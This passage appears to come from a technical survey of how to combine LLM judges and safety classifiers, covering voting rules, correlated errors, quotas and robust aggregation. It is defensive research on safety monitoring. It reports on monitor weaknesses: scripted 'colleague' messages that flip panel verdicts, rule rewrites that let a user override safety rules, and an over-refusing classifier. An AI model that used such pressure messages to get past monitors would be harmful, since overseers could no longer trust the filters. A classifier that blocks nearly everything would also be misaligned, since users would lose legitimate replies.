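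The same training also made a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, substantially more consistent, but afterwards it almost always answered "yes, this breaks a rule" when given the full list. If most replies break at least one of the 57 rules when the model judges each rule separately, answering "yes" every time earns a high reward. Used as a filter, the model would block nearly everything, so a developer who trains for consistency also needs to check the false refusal rate.

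Liao and colleagues also tried changing the rules while keeping the same judge. Their program, RuleForge, uses a language model both to find scenarios where different readings of the rules lead to different decisions and to rewrite the rules to reduce that disagreement, with a penalty for departing from the rules' original intent. The two best rewrites removed Gemma's contradictions on 17.8% and 21.4% of all test scenarios and introduced new ones on about 4%.

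Both rewrites added explicit priorities and exceptions. One ranks the user's explicit instructions above the safety and legal rules when they conflict. Judges may well apply that list more consistently, but the order is wrong for a safety filter because a user could override a safety rule by asking. Liao and colleagues say people should check every list RuleForge produces, and that whoever designs the rules should choose the priorities.

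### When the full list gives the better reading

The Model Spec comes with no official answers, so Liao and colleagues could measure only whether a judge's answers agreed with each other, and none of these figures is an error rate. When a judge finds a violation in a separate call but not when given the full list, either answer could be right.

Lawyers often have good reason to interpret a provision in light of the full text. Liao and colleagues cite the legal principles that a text must be read as a whole and that its provisions should be read as compatible where possible. For example, one of the 57 rules is "Be concise and conversational" and another calls for thorough answers. A long reply to a difficult tax question may break the first rule read alone, but a sensible reader of both would accept it. Reading the rules together may explain many of the lenient shifts on style.

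Some safety cases are also arguable. In one scenario, a slightly drunk passenger asks whether to take the wheel from a much drunker husband, and the AI says yes. GPT-OSS-120B judged that this answer encouraged illegal behaviour when given only the rule about that, but classified it as safe when given the full list of 57 rules. Another rule on the list tells the AI to try to prevent imminent harm, which partly supports the second judgment, although the couple could also have pulled over and called for help.

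Yu and colleagues found similarly mixed results using GPT-4.1 as a reference judge on HealthBench. The two smallest models agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they judged all the criteria together (77.3% versus 72.9% for Qwen3-8B, and 72.6% versus 70.2% for Llama-3.1-8B). The two larger models agreed with it slightly more often when they judged each criterion alone. GPT-4.1 can be wrong too, so these results don't show which method is more accurate, but they give no reason to treat answers from separate calls as the truth.

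However, context can justify a change only if it is relevant. The order of the list and a criterion from another conversation both altered verdicts, which no principle of interpretation allows. Liao and colleagues point out that in law, statutes and established hierarchies usually specify how provisions interact. A developer can do the same by including each rule's exceptions in the prompt for that rule. The judge then gets the relevant exceptions without the 50 or so other rules that shouldn't affect its answer.

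### Accuracy and cost on human-labelled rubrics

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared model judgments with human labels. They mainly studied decision models, which take an item and a list of questions with fixed possible answers and return a probability for each answer without writing any text. They tested two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, against three inexpensive language models on 5,003 item-criterion pairs from nine samples of essays, chat replies, dialogues and other text. The language models judged each item twice, once with a separate request for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single request.

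Each decision model had 27 comparisons, one for each combination of three language models and nine samples. The table shows how many were statistically significant, and each language model's cost as a multiple of Jev's.

| | One criterion per request | Whole rubric per request |
|---|---|---|
| Jev more accurate / less accurate | 4 / 4 | 4 / 3 |
| Decider more accurate / less accurate | 8 / 5 | 8 / 6 |
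| Cost of GPT-5.6 Luna | 29× | 16× |
| Cost of Gemini 3.8 Flash | 325× | 182× |
| Cost of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66× | 54× |

The decision models' answers are the same in both columns, so any change comes from the language models. The decision models didn't win more comparisons in the right-hand column, as they would have if reading the whole rubric at once had badly hurt the language models' accuracy. This suggests that asking a handful of questions together can be harmless. But the rubrics had only about five criteria per item, mostly about quality, so the result is weak evidence about a list of 57 rules.

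Judging one criterion at a time took nearly five times as many requests as judging all the criteria together, but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Providers charge less for input they have cached from recent requests, and about 80% of Luna's input in the one-criterion runs was cached.

Decision models are cheap. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens and the Decider costs $0.02, with no charge for output. But they made many of the same mistakes as language models, so adding one to a panel of language models may bring less variety than its design suggests. Decision models also answer every question about an item in one request, so their answers might influence each other. Rao and Callison-Burch did not test whether they do. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), the launch post for a rival decision model, warns that bundled questions affect each other's answers in most such systems. Zentropi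 says it trained its own model to keep the answers independent, but it still suggests asking again, one question at a time, when the model's confidence is low and the decision is sensitive.

### Hard rules and matters of style

The developer should use a separate call for a rule that nothing should override, such as the ban on giving out private data. The prompt should contain the rule, its definitions and its written exceptions, and nothing about tone or length. Classifiers judge more leniently when the list of questions is longer, which produces false approvals, the dangerous error for a rule like this.

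A single call can judge several matters of style, since a judge must consider conciseness and thoroughness together to balance them. An overall judgment may even work better than a list of criteria, as it did for the lawyers in JudgmentBench. The result should be a score rather than a reason to block a reply, because a rule like "Be creative" would block many plain, correct answers.

With $n$ classifiers and $k$ rules, asking about each rule separately takes $nk$ requests per reply, while giving each classifier the full list takes $n$. For three classifiers and 57 rules, that is 171 requests instead of 3. If the developer asks separately about only the 20 rules ranked highest in the Model Spec and puts the other 37 into one prompt, each classifier needs 21 requests and the panel needs 63. The assistant's pipeline uses three prompts per classifier (P, Q and one about style), so the whole panel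 needs only nine requests.

Separate calls also affect which vote to use, because verdict voting gets stricter with every added check. Suppose again that each classifier wrongly flags 1% of innocent replies on each of 57 rules, and that all errors are independent. With three classifiers, voting on derived verdicts would block 40% of innocent replies, while voting on sub-judgments would block 1.7%. A developer who asks about a long list one rule at a time therefore has a strong reason to vote on each rule.

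To save money, a developer might send the full list first and then make separate calls only for doubtful answers, as Zentropi suggests. This works only if the model has low confidence when the other rules in the list cause an error. It may miss a violation with high confidence, and the developer would then not make a second call. Following up only on reported violations would be worse, because it could correct false refusals but not false approvals.

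The asked verdict is still useful because it can reflect a fault that none of the listed questions cover, such as a private address in a reply when the policy doesn't mention privacy. The developer can add it as one more question, "Is there any other reason not to send this reply?", and record the answer separately from the derived verdict. For the assistant's three classifiers, that raises the number of requests per reply from nine to twelve.

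## Checking for shared errors and faulty classifiers

The error rates calculated earlier assume that mistakes are independent. That assumption can fail in two ways. Classifiers may make shared errors, where several get the same question wrong on the same reply, for example because none of them recognises a foreign phone number as private data. A classifier may also give linked answers, where its answers to different questions depend on each other, as in the halo effect. Both problems make sub-judgment voting and verdict voting disagree less often without making the pipeline safer.

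### What dependence does to the two procedures

Suppose three classifiers, each with a competence of 0.8, give identical answers on a random half of all replies. On that half, the panel performs the same as one classifier, which sends a safe reply with probability 0.8² = 0.64 under either procedure. On the other half, their errors are independent and the earlier rates apply. Sub-judgment voting therefore sends (80.3% + 64%)/2 = 72.1% of safe replies, and verdict voting sends 67.2%.

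For linked answers, suppose instead that the classifiers err independently of one another, but that each one's answers to P and Q match as often as possible given a competence of 0.8 on both questions. On a safe reply, a classifier answers "yes" to both questions 80% of the time and "no" to both 20% of the time. In each cell below, the first figure is for sub-judgment voting and the second is for verdict voting.

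| | Independent errors | Shared errors on half of replies | Linked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies sent | 80.3% / 70.5% | 72.1% / 67.2% | 89.6% / 89.6% |
| Replies failing one check sent | 9.3% / 6.9% | 12.7% / 11.4% | 10.4% / 10.4% |
| Replies failing both checks sent | 1.1% / 0.5% | 2.5% / 2.2% | 10.4% / 10.4% |
| Safe replies on which the procedures disagree | 9.8% | 4.9% | 0% |

Shared errors make every rate worse, because a vote corrects a mistake only if most of the panel avoids it. False approvals of replies with one fault rise by two thirds under verdict voting and by about a third under sub-judgment voting. The break-even formula still gives 4, since all the disagreements come from the independent half, but the choice between the two methods makes less difference.

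When a classifier's answers are linked, more safe replies get through, but so do more replies with two faults. Each classifier normally has two chances to object to such a reply. With linked answers, a classifier that misses one fault also misses the other, and sub-judgment voting becomes about ten times as likely to send the reply.

The procedures disagreed half as often in one case and never in the other, but false approvals rose in both, so a drop in disagreements alone does not show that a panel is safer.

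### Asking one model several times

The simplest panel is a single model that answers the same question several times. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether voting on such answers helps, and whether it helps more when the requests vary. The models read contracts and marked statements about them as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. In one experiment, four models judged one statement about each of 30 contracts twelve times with the same request, and twelve more times with four versions of the request. The versions differed in whether the model saw the 16 other statements about the contract, whether it had to judge those too, and in what order it had to answer.

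Zhang and colleagues then compared single answers with majorities of three. With identical requests, voting changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points, depending on the model. With varied requests, the gain was between 0.19 and 1.11 points, and none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. On 93 further contracts, where all the requests varied, voting made three of the four models slightly less accurate:

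| Model | Change from voting, in points | Share of errors from statements the model got wrong the same way all 12 times | Share of unanimous answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −1.02 | 74% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.36 | 61% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −0.65 | 43% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.63 | 42% | 92% |

The third column explains most of this. If a model gives the same wrong answer twelve times, every majority drawn from those answers is wrong. Jev was the most consistent of the four and gave the same answer every time on 84 of the 93 contracts, but 17 of those 84 answers were wrong. Three calls to one model cost about three times as much as one call and, on this evidence, add almost no accuracy.

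### Choosing models that fail differently

Combining different models helps only if they make errors on different items, and whether they come from different developers is a poor predictor of that. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven developers on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The three pairs with the most strongly correlated errors each contained models from different developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Keeping only the best model from each developer made the remaining models' errors more correlated on average.

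Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better guide in the text that models write. They compared two models' responses to the same prompt by compressing them, as a zip program would. Let $a$ and $b$ be the compressed lengths of the two responses, with $a$ the smaller, and let $c$ be the compressed length of both joined together. The distance between the responses is

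$$d = \frac{c - a}{b}$$

If one response repeats patterns found in the other, joining them adds little length and the distance is small. Tieman and Markou also shuffled the bytes of every response and measured the distances again, so they could subtract the part explained by the texts' length and mix of characters.

They calculated this for 38 models from 100 open-ended prompts, then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks. On all ten, pairs of models that were further apart chose the same wrong answer less often. The correlation between distance and shared errors averaged a modest −0.216 after controlling for the models' accuracy and how similar their responses were in meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the compression measure was held fixed. Under majority voting, five-model panels chosen for a high score on the measure gave about a tenth fewer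 wrong answers than equally capable panels.

The benefit may be smaller for safety checks. A benchmark question can have many wrong answers, so models that are all wrong may split their votes and leave the panel with no majority, which Tieman and Markou count as no answer. Whether a reply contains private data is a yes-or-no question, so two classifiers that are both wrong always agree. The developer can still use the measure to shortlist models without labelled data, but should then test the shortlist on the actual checks.

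### Giving less weight to judges that err together

Once a panel exists, a developer can replace the plain majority with a rule that allows for correlated votes. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, developed one at Amazon. For a yes-or-no question with the correct answer $y$, let $J_j$ be 1 if judge $j$ votes yes and 0 otherwise. The model gives a pattern of votes the probability

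$$P(J \mid y) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} J_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} J_j J_k\Big)$$

The number $h_j$ measures judge $j$'s tendency to vote yes. A positive $W_{jk}$ means that judges $j$ and $k$ vote yes together more often than their separate tendencies would predict. The method doesn't need correct answers. It estimates the probability that the correct answer for each item is yes, uses these probabilities to estimate $h_j$ and $W_{jk}$, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize.

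In the simpler version, the connections between judges are the same whatever the correct answer is, so the result is a weighted vote that can count two near-duplicate judges as less than two. In the fuller version, the connections may depend on the correct answer, so the pattern of agreement is itself evidence. For example, if judges tend to vote alike on real violations and split on innocent replies, close agreement suggests a violation.

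Balasubramanian and colleagues tested both versions with ten judge models on three tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a news summary is correct. The table gives the accuracy of each rule.

| Task | Plain majority | Weighted vote that assumes independence | Same connections for both answers | Connections depend on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
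| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The better of the two new rules beat the independent weighted vote by 7 to 10 points. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found less benefit from such corrections. On its main dataset, its panel scored 22 points below what independent voters of the same accuracy would achieve, and across four datasets the best stable method closed at most 11% of such a gap. The stable methods it tried weight judges by their estimated reliability and ignore which judges err together. This may explain part of the difference, although the tasks and judges also differed. Reweighting can do little when every judge is wrong, as all nine were on 5.1% of the items.

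A safety pipeline could fit the model separately for P and Q and then apply the decision rule to the results. But a panel of three is too small to fit the model from unlabelled votes. Three yes-or-no votes can form only eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers, and even the simpler version of the model has ten unknowns. Rare violations also leave few examples to learn from. Balasubramanian and colleagues used between 1,000 and 3,000 items per task. If 1% of replies contain private data, 3,000 replies include only about 30 examples.

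*CARE* (2026) similarly models hidden influences, such as a reply's length or formality, that push all the judges in the same direction. A developer can also look for groups of judges that usually vote together, without fitting any model. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* recommends this because such groups can reveal a shared reading of the rubric, even when the final label stays the same.

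### Keeping the votes separate

A pipeline can also create shared errors by showing every classifier the same misleading text before they vote. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six open models judge items from six safety datasets, first alone and then after a message listing the opinions of six invented colleagues. In one version the colleagues all gave the wrong label, and in another they all abstained. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models called it unsafe. The false-alarm rates on harmless items were as follows.

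| | Average model | Majority of six |
|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| After six colleagues abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| After six colleagues said "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

One of the harmless items was a request for the best way to gut a fish. All six models classified it as safe when they judged it alone but as unsafe after reading the message.

Voting reduced false alarms in the first two rows and increased them in the third. Four of the models followed a push towards "unsafe" nearly every time, and four flags are enough for a majority. The message made most of the models wrong more than half the time on harmless items, and at that level Condorcet's theorem works in reverse, so voting adds errors. This drop in accuracy caused the increase, rather than a subtle similarity between the models that only a correlation would reveal.

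Pushes toward "safe" verdicts had less effect, raising the panel's rate of missed harmful items only from 6.3% to 7.7%. This offers little reassurance about the assistant, because a single message from a supposed senior reviewer could make some models approve harmful items. The message overturned 99.4% of the correct "unsafe" verdicts from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and none from two others.

Hu and Qu tested scripted messages, not live discussions, but a pipeline should still give each classifier the reply and its question without showing it the others' votes. Telling the model to think independently is a weak substitute, since it reversed only 44% of the changed verdicts in the one model on which Hu and Qu could measure this reliably.

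### When one judge breaks

A classifier can also fail alone. It may return text that the pipeline cannot read, or give everything the top score. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, studied what such a judge does to a panel that averages its members' scores. Suppose that judge $i$ fails with probability $\alpha_i$, and that its scores then average $\mu_i$ instead of the true score $y^\star$. The expected error of the average of $N$ judges is

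$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\,(\mu_i - y^\star)$$

Averaging over $N$ judges divides the error in one faulty score by $N$, but that error can be arbitrarily large, so adding judges doesn't limit how wrong the average can be. If two judges score a reply 4 and the third returns 400, the average is 136, while the median is still 4.

Rubrics usually produce several scores at once, and a broken judge may give a combination that is strange only when seen whole. RoPoLL, the method that Acharya and colleagues propose, therefore uses the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' score lists:

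$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z - \hat{y}_i \rVert$$

For example, let the true scores on two criteria be (2.5, 2.5) on a scale from 0 to 5. Two sound judges give (2, 2) and (3, 3), and a broken one gives (0, 5).

| Method | Combined scores | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (1.67, 3.33) | 1.18 |
| Median of each criterion separately | (2, 3) | 0.71 |
| Geometric median | (2.21, 2.79) | 0.41 |

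The geometric median keeps the error bounded as long as fewer than half of the judges are faulty, so a panel of three can tolerate one faulty judge but not two.

Acharya and colleagues tested panels of three open models on three sets of scored responses, replacing between 0% and 50% of the scores with faulty ones. How much the method helped depended on the fault:

- With wild scores far outside the scale, the average's typical error reached about 4,951 in the worst case, compared with 9.2 for RoPoLL.
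- With 30% of score lists replaced by random extremes within the scale, RoPoLL's error was about 19% lower than the average's for one small panel (1.18 versus 1.45). That panel also did better than a single judge 18 times its combined size, which suffered the same faults.
- With scores of zero or inverted scores, the two methods were close.
- With no faults, RoPoLL's error was at most 6.4% higher than the average's.

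The most dramatic result is the easiest to prevent, because a pipeline can reject any score outside the scale. On a scale from 0 to 5, one of three judges can then shift the average by at most 1.67 points. Most of the injected fault rates were also higher than the natural rates. Unreadable outputs averaged 0.6% on one dataset and 3.4% on another, although the smallest model reached 33% on the second.

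A majority vote on yes-or-no answers already has this protection, since a broken classifier has only one vote however badly it fails. RoPoLL is therefore useful mainly for pipelines that average scores. It does not protect against shared errors, because when most judges make the same mistake, the geometric median moves to it. The guarantee covers both hostile and accidentally faulty judges, but only while they are a minority. The incentive to misreport strategically is a separate problem.

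An unreadable output also links a classifier's answers, because it affects every question in the request. If the pipeline records unreadable outputs as "no violation found", a single formatting error clears both P and Q. The pipeline should record unreadable outputs as missing votes.

### Estimating the number of independent votes

To find out how much a panel's members duplicate each other, the developer needs replies with known correct answers. For one question, such as Q, the calculation has three steps. First, mark each classifier right or wrong on every reply. Then, for each pair of classifiers $j$ and $k$, calculate the correlation between their errors:

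$$\phi_{jk} = \frac{b_{jk} - p_j p_k}{\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)\,p_k(1-p_k)}}$$

where $p_j$ and $p_k$ are their error rates and $b_{jk}$ is the share of replies on which both are wrong. Finally, put the average correlation $\bar\phi$ over all pairs into a formula from survey statistics that gives the effective number of votes from $n$ classifiers:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\phi}$$

In the example where the classifiers give identical answers on half the replies, each classifier is wrong 20% of the time, and any two are both wrong on 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 12% of replies. The correlation between their errors is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5, so the three classifiers are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent votes.

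Real panels do no better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found an average correlation of 0.391 among its nine judges, making them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The first five alone provided an average of 1.96, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. Using a similar formula, Acharya and colleagues estimate that panels of three are equivalent to about 1.5 independent votes.

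The calculation has to use the judges' errors, not their votes, because votes also agree when the judges are right. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), on predicting the results of A/B tests, uses the correlation between votes to estimate that a panel of 16 judges is worth 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. By that method, a panel of perfect judges would count as a single vote. Where correct answers are available, the same paper recommends checking whether judges agree with one another more than with the truth. If they do, their consensus reflects something they share other than accuracy.

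Each question needs its own estimate, because classifiers may share a blind spot for private data and none for dangerous instructions. Within each question, the developer should separate the replies that pass the check from those that fail it. If 99% of the sample contains no violation, a pooled figure mostly measures false flags, not missed violations. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the effective number ranged from 1.85 to 2.40 depending on the correct answer, and the estimates became stable at about 200 items. For Q, that suggests collecting around 200 replies that contain private data and another 200 that do not.

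The effective number measures duplication, not error, so the developer should also count how often the majority is wrong on the same replies, with the full panel and with each member left out in turn. This can expose a member that makes the panel less accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from the nine judges raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, and removing any one of five other judges also improved it.

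To check whether a classifier's answers to P and Q are linked, the developer can take replies that share the same correct answers to both questions, such as entirely safe replies, and correlate the classifier's answers to P with its answers to Q. A correlation well above zero means that the classifier is not judging the two questions separately, and that a reply with two faults is more likely to get through than expected from the separate error rates.

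## Setting quotas, vetoes and probability thresholds

In every example so far, a check fails when most of the classifiers flag it, but a developer can set a different quota for each check. If one flag is enough, any classifier can veto the reply, and if all of them must flag it, any one can clear it.

### How many flags a check needs

Suppose that each of $n$ classifiers flags a reply with probability $f$, independently of the others. The probability that at least $k$ of them flag it is

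$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ of } n) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} f^j (1-f)^{n-j}$$

$f$ is the share of replies of a given type that a classifier flags. At a competence of 0.8, it is 0.8 for replies that break the rule and 0.2 for harmless replies. If one flag is enough, three classifiers miss a violation only when all three miss it (0.2³ = 0.008), but they wrongly flag a harmless reply unless all three clear it (1 − 0.8³ = 0.488). The last two columns of the table apply the same quota to both P and Q.

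| Flags needed | Violation flagged | Harmless reply flagged | Safe replies sent | Replies failing one check sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 26.2% | 0.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 89.6% | 10.4% | 80.3% | 9.3% |
| 3 of 3 | 51.2% | 0.8% | 98.4% | 48.4% |

Giving each classifier a veto on every check ends the conflict between the two levels of voting. The pipeline then sends a reply only if no classifier objects to anything, which is the same as requiring every derived verdict to be "send". It also causes more false refusals. If three classifiers each wrongly flag 1% of innocent replies on each of ten checks, vetoes on all ten block 26% of innocent replies, while majorities block 0.3%. A veto on one check and majorities on the other nine block 3.2%.

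Shared errors make both vetoes and unanimity rules less effective. In the earlier example, where the classifiers give identical answers on half of all replies, a veto catches 89.6% of violations instead of 99.2%, and a unanimity rule wrongly flags 10.4% of harmless replies instead of 0.8%.

The same votes can produce very different results under different quotas. In *Privacy Washing* (2026), three judge models looked for contradictions in companies' privacy policies. They confirmed 32 by majority but only 12 unanimously. This difference is larger than the statistical uncertainty in the counts.

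*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested a veto on a panel of three judges that could label the evidence about a claim as conflicting. In 27 cases the panel took a side on conflicting evidence. In 13 of these, one judge had voted "conflicting" and the other two outvoted it. In the other 14, none of the judges had, so no quota could have corrected the mistake. Letting one "conflicting" vote decide raised the share of conflicts found from 77.3% to 89.3% but lowered accuracy on the one-sided cases from 78.0% to 67.0%.

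A low quota for rejection is most useful when the judges tend to approve too much. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four "invalid" votes were enough to reject, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. It still missed more than two thirds of the invalid feedback, and Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

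### Unanimous panels at MagicSchool

The opposite quota suits a team with too many false alarms. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses 21 evaluators to check the tools' output for faults such as mishandled crises, excessive praise or wrong mathematics. Each evaluator is a judge model with a rubric for one kind of fault. They run offline, so a flag sends a case to an analyst but doesn't block anything. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second model failed to confirm 94% of the 140,000 faults the evaluators flagged over six months.

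The team made three changes. It ran most evaluators several times on each case and raised a main alert only if the case failed every run. It also chose a judge model for each evaluator and rewrote rubrics to reserve a "fail" for clear and serious faults. The results below are from a benchmark of 2,482 artificial cases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real faults among them | 24 | 43 |
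| Precision (share of flags that were real) | 0.6% | 48.9% |

False flags fell by 99%. The evaluators also caught all 570 cases in a separate set of egregious faults, which the team wrote to be unmistakable. One evaluator had only 12 of these cases, the fewest of any, so its perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as 73.5%. The set didn't test borderline faults. The team used the benchmark to choose the settings, so the improvement may be smaller on new cases.

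Voting accounts for only part of the gain. In an early trial on three evaluators, the team kept the rubrics fixed and went from one run of the model to three, which cut flags by about 40%. If voting cut all 4,002 flags by the same share without removing any real faults, precision would rise only from 0.6% to 1.0%. Five of the final evaluators use a single run, so their improvement came entirely from the new rubrics and models. Rohlfs and colleagues conclude from their logs that the rubric changes mattered most, although they didn't test each change separately.

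Voting also can't explain why the evaluators found more real faults. With the same model and rubric, a panel that must agree unanimously should flag no more cases than a single run. The increase from 24 to 43 must therefore come from the other changes, such as stricter wording in nine of the rubrics, or from the different methods the team used to check the flags before and after those changes.

Requiring a unanimous vote to flag a case takes little computation, because the team runs the judges one after another and stops as soon as one passes the case. If each judge wrongly flags 20% of harmless cases, a panel of three needs an average of 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24 runs per harmless case. Under a veto rule, where one flag is enough, the team can stop early only when a judge flags the case, so a harmless case needs an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44 runs.

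Rohlfs and colleagues say their rule would be wrong for front-line moderation, which is the assistant's situation. At a competence of 0.8, it would let through nearly half of the replies that contain private data. But the assistant can still record split votes for lower-priority review, as their system does, instead of discarding them.

### "And", "or" and majority on the same data

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2026) compared combination rules on a task unrelated to safety, classifying speakers in recordings of city council meetings as officials or members of the public. Three methods, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 1,761 speakers, of whom 692 were members of the public. The "and" and "or" rows combine the same two methods, and the majority row uses all three. The speaker counts follow from the published precision and recall (the share of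 members of the public that a rule found).

| Rule for the label "public" | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Correctly labelled "public" | Wrongly labelled "public" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods agree ("and") | 93.0% | 65.2% | 84.4% | 451 | 34 |
| Two of three (majority) | 89.5% | 77.7% | 87.7% | 538 | 63 |
| Either method is enough ("or") | 81.2% | 82.4% | 85.6% | 570 | 132 |

Switching from the "and" rule to majority voting found 87 more members of the public and added 29 errors. Switching from majority voting to the "or" rule found only 32 more and added another 69 errors. Majority voting was the most accurate rule, but its lead over the best single method, which scored 86.7%, was not statistically significant.

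A safety team shouldn't expect precision this high, because 39% of these speakers belonged to the group the rules were meant to detect. If the rules detected violations at the same rates but only 1% of replies contained one, precision would be about 17% for the "and" rule and 6% for the "or" rule.

### Abstentions and missing votes

A quota also needs a rule for classifiers that give no answer. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes a system that labels sponsored passages in YouTube videos for children. Some labels mark possible breaches of consumer law, such as undisclosed advertising. Nine trained classifiers vote, and the system adopts a label if at least five name it. A classifier that doesn't name a label counts as a vote against it.

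A fixed vote quota is harder to reach when some of the classifiers can't output the label. In one version of the system, three of the nine classifiers were specialists that weren't trained on the most common labels, so those labels needed five votes from the other six. If each of the six independently outputs a correct label with probability 0.8, the label gets at least five votes 65.5% of the time. If all nine could output it with that probability, it would get at least five votes 98.0% of the time. A panel with a privacy specialist should therefore base its quota only on the classifiers that can judge the question.

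The system also has a default for questions where each classifier must choose exactly one label. If the votes split 4–3–2, no label reaches the required five votes, so the system chooses the most frequent label in the training data, even if that label came last. Choosing the leading label instead would have changed only 3 of 503 test predictions.

Lowering the quota for the legal labels from five votes to four raised the score from 0.715 to 0.732 on the 504 passages that Steigerwald and colleagues used for development. On the hidden test, the score was 0.648 with four votes and 0.651 with five. Both differences are small, and a few hundred examples are often too few to choose between neighbouring quotas.

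In Jain and colleagues' study, 9.7% of the judges' answers were initially missing or unusable. This hurt the majority rule, because an item needed eight "valid" votes out of 14 and a missing vote counted against it. Missing votes had little effect on the rule of four "invalid" votes, which counted only objections. But a safety pipeline that counts only flags would send every reply if all the classifiers crashed, so it should also require a minimum number of usable answers.

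### Counting evidence and costs

A quota gives every flag the same weight. The alternative is to ask how probable a violation is, given all the votes, and whether that probability justifies a block. Nagananda, Varshney and Varshney (2026), in *Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design*, set out such a rule for laboratories that each recommend an experiment. For a single safety check, $u$ is again the share of replies that break the rule and $C$ the cost of a false approval relative to a false refusal. Classifier $j$ detects a share $r_j$ of violations and clears a share $s_j$ of harmless replies, and $v_j$ is 1 if it flags this reply and 0 if it doesn't. The pipeline should block the reply if

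$$\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \sum_j \left[ v_j \log\frac{r_j}{1-s_j} + (1-v_j)\log\frac{1-r_j}{s_j} \right] > \log\frac{1}{C}$$

The first term reflects how common violations are. Each flag adds evidence of a violation, and each clearance subtracts some. The right-hand side sets the amount of evidence needed, which falls as false approvals become more harmful.

The following table applies the formula to three classifiers with $r$ and $s$ both 0.8, when 1% of replies break the rule.

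| Flags | Probability of a violation | Block if a false approval is worse than a false refusal by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 3.9% | 25 times |
| 1 | 0.25% | 396 times |
| 0 | 0.02% | 6,336 times |

A majority quota is therefore right for cost ratios between 25 and 396, and a veto is right above that.

Nagananda and colleagues prove that simple majority voting is the best rule if the possible answers are equally likely beforehand, all judges are equally reliable, and all mistakes are equally costly. Safety checks rarely meet any of these conditions. If judges differ in reliability, their votes should have different weights. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) gives the weight for a judge that is right with probability $a$ on either kind of item as $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. A judge at 0.5 is guessing and gets zero weight. A judge at 0.6 gets 0.41 and a judge at 0.9 gets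 2.20, so one judge at 0.9 outweighs two at 0.6.

The same approach can help decide whether to vote on the sub-judgments or on the final decision. In *Optimal Decision Rules for the Discursive Dilemma*, Alabert, Farré and Montes (2023) looked for the best rule among all possible rules for deciding whether P and Q both hold, instead of comparing a few familiar ones. They required only that the rule treat P and Q alike and that changing a vote in favour of P or Q never turn "send" into "block". In their model, the best rule depends only on $x-t$ and $y-z$, where $x$ classifiers accept both statements, $y$ accept only P, $z$ accept only Q and $t$ accept neither. The sum of these two numbers is the margin of yes over no on P, and their difference is the margin on Q, so the best rule needs only the separate vote tallies for P and Q.

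Verdict voting counts only the classifiers that answer yes to both P and Q, which is $x$. If eleven classifiers split into $x=5$, $y=3$, $z=3$ and $t=0$, both P and Q pass 8 to 3, but verdict voting blocks the reply. If they split into $x=6$, $y=2$, $z=2$ and $t=1$, both still pass 8 to 3, but verdict voting sends it, even though the evidence in the model is identical. A developer who finds sub-judgment voting too lenient can therefore do at least as well by requiring stronger tallies as by moving the vote to the verdict. This assumes that the classifiers are equally competent and that their answers to P and Q are independent. If the answers are linked, it can matter which classifiers cast which votes.

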